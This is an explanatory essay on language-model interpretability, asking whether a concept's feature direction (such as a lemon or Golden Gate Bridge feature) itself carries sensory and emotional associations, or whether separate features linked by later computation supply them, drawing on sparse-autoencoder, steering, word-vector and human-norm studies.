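# Whether a language model's features for concepts also encode sensations and feelings

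## What a feature is and what it could carry

A large language model is a neural network that computes, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next piece of text. It does this through calculations on long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for, and they have found many patterns in them that correspond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a lemon, an error in computer code or fear. They call such a pattern a feature.

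Lemons are yellow and taste sour, the thought of biting into one makes the mouth water, and most people would call the fruit mildly pleasant. These are associations, meaning sensory or emotional properties that people link with a concept but that are not the concept itself. Language models have such links in some form, since any current model will answer that lemons are sour, but it is an open question where the links are. Sourness might be part of the lemon feature itself, it might be a separate feature that the model's computation connects to the lemon feature, or the model might only record which words tend to appear together.

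### Directions in the residual stream

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Every layer reads them, computes something (drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens too), and adds the result to what was there. With $h_l$ for the vectors that reach layer $l$ and $F_l$ for what that layer computes,

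$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to it, whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A vector of $D$ numbers is also a point in a $D$-dimensional space. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in this space. On this hypothesis, the further the stream extends along the lemon direction, the more strongly the model represents lemons at that point in the text. A feature is a direction or learned unit in a model's internal activity that stands for something a person can name.

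Networks seem to hold more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Only $D$ directions can stand at right angles to one another in $D$ dimensions, so beyond that number some must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe what follows. If the stream is a sum of feature directions $w_j$, each scaled by a value $f_j$, then a reading along the direction $w_i$ gives

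$$w_i \cdot h = f_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference, the contribution to one feature's reading from every other feature that overlaps with it and has a nonzero value on the same text. So a small overlap between a lemon direction and a sourness direction might be a side effect of fitting many features into the same space, rather than a sign that the model associates lemons with sourness.

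The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 for directions that agree, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions drawn at random typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. A value of 0.3 there is far from chance, though it looks small to anyone used to correlations.

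### Three ways to find a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, separate from the language model. It learns from snapshots of the language model's activity, and its task is to rewrite each snapshot as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. For a snapshot $x$, its encoder computes how active feature $i$ is, and its decoder adds the active features up again:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_{i}.$$

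ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the version Templeton and colleagues use, training minimises the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i \rVert$. The squared distance penalises a bad reconstruction and the sum penalises activity, so most features end up at zero on most texts. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and decoder weights, which give the direction it contributes. "The feature's direction" normally means the decoder weights.

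An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers name them afterwards. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, use a typical procedure. For each of 36,864 features from a small model, they collected the 16 passages that activated it most strongly and had another language model write a short description. A label written this way reflects only the feature's strongest activations. If a "lemon" feature is also weakly active on vinegar, the label will not mention vinegar.

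A concept vector starts from a concept chosen in advance. One averages the model's activity over a set $C$ of texts about the concept and subtracts the average over a set $B$ of other texts:

$$v = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

An emotion vector is a concept vector for a word such as "calm" or "afraid". If activity is a sum of feature directions as above, the concept vector, as a difference of means, is also a sum of those directions, each weighted by how much more active its feature is in $C$ than in $B$. Texts about lemons mention sour tastes more often than other texts do, so the lemon vector will contain some of the sourness direction, even in a model that keeps lemons and sourness on perfectly separate directions.

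The choice and number of texts also matter. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which an SAE feature changed the model's output as they expected, and built difference vectors for the same concepts from only a few examples each. Two of the vectors worked about as well as the SAE features, and the other five gave no useful control over the output. Templeton and colleagues add that difference vectors, the simpler method, may do as well as SAE features or better when built from more examples.

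A probe is a simple predictor fitted to labelled examples. It is usually linear, with the form $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, where $y$ might be how sour people say a thing is. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the property can be read from $h$. This is a modest result, and Shi and colleagues put it near the lower end of their scale of claims about a feature, because the network may never use that property. Claims near the upper end need an intervention.

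The simplest way to steer a model is to add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream and observe how the output changes. With an SAE, one can instead clamp a feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value $c$. Templeton and colleagues split the activity into the SAE's reconstruction and a leftover error. At every token, they change the one feature in the reconstruction, add the unchanged error back and run the later layers. Because only that feature changes, clamping is equivalent to adding $(c - f_i(x))\,W^{\text{dec}}_i$ to the stream.

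They found that steering typically produced interesting results only when it set a feature to values outside the range the feature reaches on ordinary text. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, while steering changes it alone. If they are right, the sourness of a lemon may be encoded in the related features that are usually active alongside the lemon feature.

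### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the SAE's reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activity, so the features failed to capture up to 35 per cent.

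One of the 34 million features was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also had the highest average activity of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. Pictures of the bridge activated it as well. The SAE had learned from text alone, but Sonnet could take images as input, so the link between picture and name came from Sonnet. The image evidence is weaker than the text evidence because the team picked the pictures by hand and filtered the features before ranking them. Some features were active on almost any picture, so the team discarded those that were also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature was the most active of those that remained.

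To check the label, the team had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly a thousand passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label well, while weaker ones extended to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the name is misleading because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* defends the name on the grounds that the largest activations affect behaviour most. That is a fair defence, but associations could well appear among the weak activations, and the team could not tell whether those reflected related ideas, low confidence, interference or a flaw in the SAE.

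The phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" also activated other features. On its last word, the five most active features included one for the word "bridge" across languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the names of particular bridges and one for famous landmarks. Anything the model associates with the bridge could be linked to any of these.

The team ranked other features by cosine similarity to find the feature's neighbours. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a San Francisco park, were close. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist sights on other continents were further still. Anthropic's announcement also lists the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the then governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. These are associations of a sort, but they are connected to the bridge through San Francisco. None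 of the neighbours named in either text is a colour, a sound or a bodily sensation. Directions can be close because their concepts are related in any way, so a sourness direction might be near a lemon direction because lemons and sourness are mentioned together in recipes.

The team then clamped the feature at ten times its maximum activation. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it had none, but with the feature clamped, its answer began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could try a version with the feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that this version recommended spending ten dollars on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison reports in his own *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked it to name a pet pelican, and it suggested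 "Golden Gate", with a remark about a "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

Amplifying the feature added a colour to the output, but it also added the cables, and the sentence leaves unclear whether the pelican or the bridge is orange. A model steered towards the bridge will mention that it is orange whether the colour is encoded in this feature or elsewhere in the network.

None of this shows whether a model has experiences. Templeton and colleagues found that features for emotions and consciousness were active when they asked Sonnet about itself, but they caution that this does not imply Sonnet has either.

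### Text and images since 2024

In a model that takes images, features shared between text and pictures are the most direct route by which something seen could enter a concept. Later work supports this sharing for some features in some models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares the top 1 per cent of SAE features for the name of a class of object with those for pictures of it in LLaVA 1.5, an open model that handles both text and images. It finds overlap for most classes examined, and describes this analysis as exploratory. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, looked at drawings made of text. They found one feature that is active on the eyes of a face typed in keyboard characters, on eyes in the code of a vector drawing, and on eyes in prose in several languages (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Visual Features Across Modalities*).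 Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. Because these drawings are themselves text, the finding concerns shape as the model can infer it from characters, without any pixels.

Other results, however, suggest that models handle images and text at least partly separately. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) argues that in models that place images and text in a common space, the same concept can lie along one direction for images and another for text. Using a single SAE for both then makes reconstruction worse, so the paper's method trains one SAE for each and matches their features afterwards. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compares equivalent tasks in pictures and in words and finds that the model uses different components for each. Performance was preserved when the components that handle the question or produce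 the answer were exchanged, but not when those that process the picture or the text itself were. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also finds distinct visual circuits, some of which support associations between images and text.

I don't expect these results to follow one rule, because how much text and images share features may depend partly on training. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports that constraints on the visual side of an SAE make its features more consistent between text and image. A current model could plausibly have a lemon feature that is active on photographs of lemons, but we would still need to test whether the yellow activates it.

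### Three meanings of "encodes"

The sentence "the lemon feature also encodes sourness" can mean three different things. The first is that the feature becomes active on sour things that are not lemons, such as vinegar. The second is that the feature's direction overlaps with a direction for sourness, meaning that the cosine between them is clearly positive. The third is that raising the feature makes the model treat other things, such as a glass of milk, as sour. People easily confuse these claims, but each can be true without the others.

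A feature that is active on both lemon juice and vinegar doesn't necessarily encode sourness. It could be active because both go into salad dressing, in which case it should also be active on olive oil, which isn't sour. Its direction could even be at right angles to sourness, because the encoder weights that determine when a feature is active are separate from the decoder weights that give its direction. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something without having any function.

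Researchers set active features to zero one at a time on two prompts and measured how the model's answer changed. The correlation between a feature's activity and its effect on the answer was only 0.12. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect on the answer "Sacramento", but they ranked 97th and 70th by activity.

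A feature can stay inactive even when its direction overlaps with one present in the stream. Suppose the lemon direction $d$ and the sourness direction $s$ both have length 1, with a cosine of 0.3, and the lemon feature's encoder has weights equal to $d$ and a bias of −2. If a passage about vinegar puts $4s$ into the stream, the encoder computes $0.3 \times 4 - 2 = -0.8$. ReLU turns that into zero, so the lemon feature does not activate.

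The overlap may also have no effect. Suppose the later layers read sourness along $r = s - 0.3d$. Then $r \cdot d = 0.3 - 0.3 = 0$, so adding any amount of the lemon direction doesn't change their reading, while $r \cdot s = 0.91$, so they still pick up nearly all of the sourness from other sources. Training could favor a correction like this if the network has to distinguish lemons from sourness.

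Effect alone is the easiest case to picture. Suppose the lemon feature's direction $d$ is orthogonal to the sourness direction $s$ at the same layer, and the feature does not activate on text about vinegar. Suppose also that a unit in a later layer reads $d$ and writes $s$, in effect storing the fact that lemons are sour. Raising the lemon feature while the model reads about milk then adds sourness to the residual stream from that later layer on.

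A feature's effect also depends on the question the model is answering. When the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California feature had little effect on the answer. A lemon feature could likewise affect answers about taste but hardly affect answers about price, so finding no sourness with a single steering prompt is weak evidence that the feature doesn't encode it.

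Mixed features complicate all three claims. A comment under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a hypothetical feature that combines the Golden Gate Bridge with positive sentiment. Someone labeling it from the passages that activate it most strongly might well call it a bridge feature and miss the sentiment. Researchers also disagree about whether SAE features are the right units.

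### Human norms as a yardstick

To judge whether a model links lemons with sourness to the right degree, we need to know how strongly people link them. Psychologists have collected such data for decades as norms, which are average ratings of words by many people. The usual source for the senses is the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, which Dermot Lynott, Louise Connell and colleagues published in 2020. Raters scored nearly 40,000 English words from 0 to 5 on how strongly they experience the thing by touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and sensation inside the body, and on how much they act on it with each of five parts of the body, such as the hand or the mouth.

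For feelings, the Glasgow Norms (2019) provide ratings of about 5,500 words on nine scales, including valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is) and arousal (how intense or calm it is). An older set by Amy Beth Warriner, Victor Kuperman and Marc Brysbaert (2013) has ratings of valence, arousal and dominance for nearly 14,000 words.

Researchers can use norms, which are people's ratings of words, to test each of the three claims. They can check whether a feature is more active on words with higher ratings, fit a probe to the ratings and compute the cosine between the probe's direction and the feature's, or have a steered model rate words and compare its ratings with people's.

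The Lancaster sensory ratings are coarse. The taste score measures how strongly people experience a thing by tasting it, but not what it tastes like, so lemon and honey can both score high. A probe for that score would detect taste in the lemon feature, but not sourness. Detecting sourness requires ratings of sourness itself, or norms in which people describe a thing's properties in their own words.

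## The view that a concept's direction includes its associations

On one view, a model's lemon direction already points partly towards sourness, so the model does not have to look up whether lemons are sour. The direction would also have a component along yellow and a smaller one along pleasant. These overlaps would be the concept's associations, and any later layer that reads the lemon vector would also get some information about the fruit's taste and pleasantness.

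This is a stronger claim than superposition, in which features overlap slightly because they share a crowded space, whatever they mean. On this view, the overlaps depend on what the features mean, and they improve the network's performance.

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) compare two ways for a network to store knowledge. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Hinton and colleagues point out that patterns at right angles to one another never interfere, but also lose the ability to generalise automatically.

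Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning this changes the connections that lead out of the units active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network now expects gorillas to like onions too, although nobody has trained it on that fact. In the simplest linear case, a later unit reads a pattern $x$ as $r \cdot x$, and learning the fact about the chimpanzee pattern $c$ adds $\eta c$ to $r$, where $\eta$ is the size of the learning step. The reading of the gorilla pattern $g$ then changes by

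$$\eta\, c \cdot g = \eta\, \lVert c \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert \cos(c, g).$$

If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, gorillas get 80 per cent of the change that chimpanzees get. A pattern at right angles to the chimpanzee pattern gets none. When the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections change the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the liking for onions stays attached to the part unique to chimpanzees.

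For lemons and vinegar, the shared part could be sourness. A network that learned from texts that vinegar curdles milk would then correctly predict that lemon juice does too. The same overlap would also transfer facts that are true only of vinegar, such as that an opened bottle keeps for years, and training would have to correct those errors.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives a reason why training would produce such overlaps. If lemons and sourness mostly occur in the same texts, interference from sourness tends to raise the lemon reading when it should be high anyway, so it helps. The paper calls this constructive interference and argues that it can produce clusters of features with related meanings when a network has to compress correlated features. But the mechanism depends only on which things occur together, so it would pull the lemon direction towards tea and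 recipes as readily as towards sourness.

### Osgood's three factors

The idea that tone is part of a word's meaning began in psychology, with research on the senses. In the late 1930s and early 1940s, Charles Osgood, Theodore Karwoski and Henry Odbert studied people who saw colours and shapes when they heard music. This is a form of synesthesia, in which a sensation in one sense regularly brings on a sensation in another. In a purely verbal test, 100 ordinary students then matched one pair of opposite adjectives with another, and 96 per cent matched "loud" with "large". People without synesthesia evidently relate qualities such as loudness and size in much the same way as people with it.

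In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum measured meaning with the semantic differential, in which people rate a concept on seven-step scales between opposite adjectives. In the first large study, 100 students rated 20 concepts, among them "lady", "boulder" and "tornado", on 50 scales. Factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements, found three interpretable dimensions. Evaluation (good or bad) accounted for 33.8 per cent of the total variance, potency (strong or weak) for 7.6 per cent and activity (active or passive) for 6.2 per cent. About half of the variance remained unexplained, partly because of error and partly because of smaller factors that the study could not isolate.

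Several of the scales used words for sensations, and most of these correlated strongly with the evaluation factor. The correlation was 0.83 for sweet–sour, 0.77 for tasty–distasteful and 0.84 for fragrant–foul. Squaring the first gives 0.69, so how good or bad people found the concept accounts for more than two thirds of the variation in sweet–sour ratings, leaving less than a third for taste and error together. This is less surprising given that none of the 20 concepts the students rated was a food. Anyone who calls a symphony or a policeman sour is probably using a metaphor. The study is good evidence that words for sensations share a pleasant or unpleasant tone with other words, but it provides little evidence about whether the taste itself is part of a concept's meaning.

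Osgood also distinguished a word's meaning from the words it brings to mind. "Needle" makes people think of "sew" and "black" makes them think of "white", but the words in each pair have different meanings. A model could learn that "lemon" and "tree" appear together without representing lemons as tree-like, so closeness between two directions could reflect either similar meaning or association.

Another of Osgood's results casts doubt on the idea of fixed shared directions. When he analysed 19 concepts separately, the relations between scales varied considerably from concept to concept, and even good–bad did not keep a constant relation to the others. Softness, for example, is good in a pillow but bad in an apple. If a model's associations also vary by concept, the cosine between soft and good describes an average over concepts and may be wrong for any particular one.

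### Flowers and insects

Word vectors let researchers look for the same structure in text. A word-vector model assigns each word a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur around it. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016; final version in *Science*, 2017), Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan used vectors from GloVe, one such model, trained on web text.

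They took 25 flowers, 25 insects, 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant words from an earlier psychological experiment. With $P$ for the pleasant words and $U$ for the unpleasant ones, each flower or insect $w$ gets the score

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{a \in P} \cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{b \in U} \cos(w,b).$$

The effect size is the average score of the flowers minus the average score of the insects, divided by the standard deviation of all 50 scores. It was 1.50, and the largest possible value is 2. For musical instruments and weapons, it was 1.53.

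In the original experiment, people sorted words faster when flowers and pleasant words shared a response than when insects and pleasant words did, with an effect size of 1.35. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing this figure directly with the similar effect size for word vectors, because the human figure comes from the reaction times of 32 people, while the other describes differences between words in a single set of vectors.

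The word lists leave some doubt about what the nearness reflects. The pleasant words include "gift", "love" and "sunrise", and the unpleasant ones include "poison", "filth" and "stink". People give flowers as gifts and use poison on insects, so part of the effect could come from shared topics rather than tone. Averaging over 25 words reduces the influence of shared topics but doesn't remove it. The musical instruments make a purely topical explanation less plausible, since bassoons and harpsichords have no such obvious connection with pleasant words like "diploma" and "rainbow".

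### Axes between opposites in Gemma 3

GloVe gives each word one vector and does no further processing, so whatever it records about a word has to be in that vector. A large language model has many layers after its first word vectors, so it could leave associations out of those vectors and compute them in later layers.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether the associations are already in the embedding matrix, the table that assigns each token its vector before any layer has computed anything. Their main results come from three versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They compared the embeddings with a survey in which 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, rated 360 words on scales like Osgood's. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale. The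 analysis kept 28 of the scales and the 301 words that are single tokens in the models.

To build a soft–hard axis, one takes ten pairs of words with opposite meanings along that scale. One subtracts the vector of the second word in each pair from that of the first, scales the difference to length 1, and averages the ten results:

$$d_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{a_j^{+} - a_j^{-}}{\lVert a_j^{+} - a_j^{-} \rVert}, \qquad N = 10.$$

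Here $a_j^{+}$ and $a_j^{-}$ are the vectors of the two opposites in pair $j$. Subtracting cancels what the opposites have in common, such as both being adjectives. Scaling gives every pair the same weight, and averaging reduces the influence of any one pair's peculiarities. A word's position on the scale is the cosine between its vector and the axis.

These positions correlated with the human ratings, with coefficients from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the scale. At 0.7, the positions account for about half the variation in the ratings, and at 0.3 for only 9 per cent. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise in the survey, because people disagree about whether a word is soft.

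So far this shows only that words lie in roughly the right places along each axis. The view also requires the axes to overlap, and in the 12-billion-parameter model many of them do. Many pairs had cosines below 0.05, but a large share were well above that, with many between 0.1 and 0.3. If people tend to rate the same things as both soft and kind, the soft–hard and kind–cruel axes should point in partly the same direction. Across all pairs of scales, the correlation between the cosines and the survey correlations was 0.76.

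Kozlowski and colleagues then applied principal components analysis, which finds the few directions that hold most of the variation, to the words' positions on the 28 scales. Three components explained 40 to 55 per cent of the variance, compared with about 11 per cent if the scales were unrelated. The first component contrasted good with bad in every size of Gemma, as in the survey. The second differed from Osgood's potency, running from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", and its main scales were blank–colourful and bland–savoury. The third was roughly activity.

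That second component is the closest the study comes to the senses, and it combines a visual scale with a taste scale. A high score for "lemon" would mark lemons as vivid, but it would not distinguish yellow from red or sour from hot.

### Whitening

If the overlaps were noise, removing them should leave the agreement with people unchanged or improve it. Kiho Park and colleagues had proposed whitening, a transformation that removes much of the overlap, as a way to steer one concept without changing others. Whitening multiplies every vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. Afterwards the vectors vary equally in every direction, so no two coordinates are correlated.

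Whitening reduced the average correlation with the human ratings by about 20 per cent. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlaps are part of what the words mean, because people's judgments rely on the same shared variation.

I would put less weight on this than they do.

Besides removing overlaps, whitening rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. If their variance is 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another, whitening halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. Directions along which words barely differ, and which may hold mostly noise, then count as much as any other. Some of the lost agreement could come from that amplified noise. The result is still evidence against the idea that the overlaps are useless by-products of crowding, since removing useless overlaps should have improved the agreement.

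### Pushing a word along one scale

Overlap matters only if the rest of the network responds to it. In their last experiment, Kozlowski and colleagues changed a word's vector along one axis and measured the model's judgments on another. They asked the model whether it associates a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. They averaged over ten pairs of opposites and both orders of presentation. Then they added an axis such as beautiful–ugly, scaled to 0.35 times the length of the vector for "winter", to that vector. They restored the vector to its original length and asked again.

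The size of the expected side effect is simple to work out. Suppose the soft–hard and kind–cruel axes have a cosine of 0.3, a value invented for this example. Let the word's vector have length 1 and start at right angles to both axes. A push of 0.35 towards soft also moves the word

$$0.35 \times 0.3 = 0.105$$

towards kind. The push has lengthened the vector to $\sqrt{1 + 0.35^2} \approx 1.06$, so restoring its length reduces the two positions to about 0.33 and 0.10. The word has become clearly softer and slightly kinder, although nobody touched the kindness axis as such.

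The larger the cosine between two axes, the more a push along one changed the models' answers about the other. In the smallest Gemma model, this effect averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The effects were smaller in the two larger Gemma models but still clearly increased with the cosine. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed a similar but somewhat weaker pattern.

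Later layers could have corrected for the overlap, as in the earlier example of lemons and sourness, so geometry alone did not guarantee this result. General disturbance doesn't explain it well either, since there is no obvious reason it would grow with the cosine between two particular axes.

The experiment does not exclude another explanation, that later layers compute a word's kindness from its softness. Training on human text would produce both that computation and the overlap between the axes, so the two would tend to be strong for the same pairs of scales. One could check by pushing along $d_{\text{soft}} - 0.3\,d_{\text{kind}}$, with both axes at length 1, which leaves the word's initial position on the kindness axis unchanged. If the answers about kindness still shifted, the later layers would have to be linking softness to kindness.

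### From word vectors to middle layers

Researchers usually look for features in a model's middle layers, where findings about the embedding matrix may not hold. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the tests about 30 per cent of the way through a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 50 per cent of the way through one with 70 billion. They gave each model four prompts about every word, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activity to get a vector for the word. They again built the axes from opposites, but no longer scaled each difference to length 1.

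Agreement with human ratings was, if anything, better. Across 360 words and 32 scales, the correlations ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. The cosines between axes again followed the pattern of the survey results. Three components explained more than 45 per cent of the variance of the axis vectors in the small model and more than 33 per cent in the large one. With 32 unrelated axes, three components would explain about 9 per cent.

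The steering experiment was also stricter in one respect. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the model's activity only at the tokens of the word being judged, by a third of the activity's length, and did not change it at the position where the model produces its answer. Moving "piano" towards beautiful could therefore make the answer "soft" more likely only by changing the representation of "piano". The side effects again correlated with the cosines.

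The side effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but Kozlowski and Boutyline found that steering an axis also had a weaker effect on the judgments it was meant to change, by a factor of about ten. They attribute the small side effects to the larger model's general resistance to steering. This seems right but may be incomplete. The model's first three components account for a lower share of variance, so its axes may also be somewhat more independent.

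The objection that the 2025 study concerns only the input therefore has an answer, at least for axes of this kind, but using the middle layers weakens the evidence in another way. A vector from the embedding matrix exists before the model has computed anything, so any association found in it must be part of the stored word. By the middle of the network, earlier layers may have retrieved facts about the word and added them to the residual stream. One of the four prompts is a request for the model's associations with the word. The prompts gave similar results, so the wording probably matters little, but defining a lemon can also involve retrieving its sourness. Finding sourness in a mid-layer lemon vector would show that it is present by that layer, but not that it was part of the lemon direction from the start.

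### Why a lemon feature may differ from a lemon vector

Both studies use vectors for whole words. Like a concept vector, the vector for "lemon" can contain some of the sourness direction even if the lemon feature has none. The studies therefore support the claim that a word's representation includes some of its associations, but they do not show whether those associations remain in the concept's feature after an SAE decomposes the representation.

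The axes have a related weakness. An axis from soft to hard depends on which ten pairs of words the researchers choose. If one pair were "gentle" and "harsh", the researchers would have built kindness into the axis themselves. It is also not obvious how to build an axis for lemon, which has no opposite.

An SAE can introduce its own bias in favour of the view. Suppose a model represents lemon and sourness with separate directions $d$ and $s$, both of length 1 and at right angles, but always adds both to the stream when the text mentions lemons. An SAE with the training objective given earlier can reconstruct $d + s$ with two features, at a penalty proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$. It can also use a single feature with the direction $d + s$, at a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The single feature reconstructs the activity equally well at a lower penalty, but its direction has a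 cosine of about 0.71 with sourness, even though the model's directions for lemon and sourness are separate. A lemon feature that overlaps with sourness could therefore be a product of the SAE's training.

SAE features cluster by meaning. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature has neighbours related to San Francisco. Researchers dispute how to interpret these clusters. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that treating overlapping features as independent directions discards information about which of them share a subspace, and that changing one inevitably perturbs others. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) goes further, proposing that overlaps encode how concepts combine. In its example, "surprise" combined with "birthday" gives joy, but combined with "diagnosis" gives anxiety.

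That example is also evidence against a simple version of the view, because a fixed pleasant or unpleasant component in the surprise direction could not produce both results. Claflin added a second network to an SAE to capture such combinations. When he clamped one of its features, the effects on emotional and formal vocabulary were not additive. The evidence is limited, since it comes from one model with 3 billion parameters, and the feature was the most sensitive of 7,500 to the conditions he tested. But it fits Osgood's finding that the relations between scales depend on the concept people are judging.

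If associations depend on context in this way, some computation must supply them in addition to any overlap between the concepts' directions. Hinton and colleagues noted that the two arrangements can be hard to distinguish. A network can give each concept its own unit and let activity spread from that unit to related ones. Activating "lemon" then activates many units, much as it would if the concept had been a distributed pattern from the start.

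## The view that associations are separate features linked by computation

On a different view, the lemon feature represents only lemons. The model has a separate feature for sourness, which a later layer activates when the lemon feature is active. The link between them is then stored in the model's weights, like the fact that Paris is in France, and the lemon feature itself does not encode taste.

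The main attraction of this view is that a model with separate features can activate sourness when the text concerns eating and leave it out otherwise. Lemon-scented soap isn't sour, and "lemon" can also mean a car that keeps breaking down. If sourness were a fixed part of the lemon direction, later layers would have to cancel it in every such case. Separate features also allow the generalisation that Hinton and colleagues described. If the model links the fact that vinegar curdles milk to the sourness feature, the fact carries over to lemon juice, because lemons activate that feature too.

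The view depends on monosemanticity, which means that each feature responds to only one concept. This is a hypothesis about SAE features. The reasoning behind it, as Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, is that if a network can use only a few units at a time, each active unit should stand for something more distinct.

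### A chain from lemon to sour

This example uses invented numbers to show how such a link could work on the prompt "The taste of a lemon is". Suppose the lemon direction $d$ and the sourness direction $s$ are perpendicular and each have length 1.

1. Early layers recognise the token "lemon" and put $3d$ into the residual stream there.
2. A unit in a later layer reads the stream along $d$ and writes along $s$. It adds $\text{ReLU}(d \cdot h - 1)\,s = 2s$, so the stream at "lemon" is now $3d + 2s$.
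3. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, copies the $2s$ to the last word, "is", where the model has to produce its answer.
4. The model compares the stream at "is" with a direction for every word it knows. This gives each word a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The sourness direction raises the logits of "sour" and "tart".

Steering works through the same unit. If someone adds $4d$ at the word "milk", whose own vector is at right angles to $d$, the unit in step 2 outputs $\text{ReLU}(4 - 1)\,s = 3s$, and the model becomes more likely to answer that milk is sour. A successful steering experiment does not distinguish between the two views, because if the directions overlapped, adding $4d$ would directly add some sourness and shift the answer the same way.

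*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) provides evidence for the kinds of step in this chain, though not for the lemon case. Liu and Deng compared each feature's encoder and decoder weights with the model's own weights, without running any text. They used this comparison to work out which input words should activate a feature, which output words it should promote, and how it should affect attention in the next layer.

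In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, many features in the first layers respond to a coherent set of input words, but hardly any do after the first third of the network. Features that promote a coherent set of output words are almost absent at the start and make up more than half of all features in the last layer. This fits a chain in which an early feature responds to "lemon" and a later one promotes "sour". Two Gemma 2 models don't show this division. Both kinds of feature are common at the start and end of the network and rarer in the middle, perhaps because Gemma uses the same table of word vectors for input and output.

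Liu and Deng then checked the predictions by setting features to zero. For each of 16 combinations of model, layer and type of weight, they took up to 100 features with a predicted word and paired each with a feature of similar size without one. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, removing the feature with a predicted word changed that word's logit more than removing its match did. Features with a predicted role in attention also had far larger effects on attention than their matched controls. So features can affect the output by directly changing words' logits or by changing what later layers attend to, and the lemon chain needs both.

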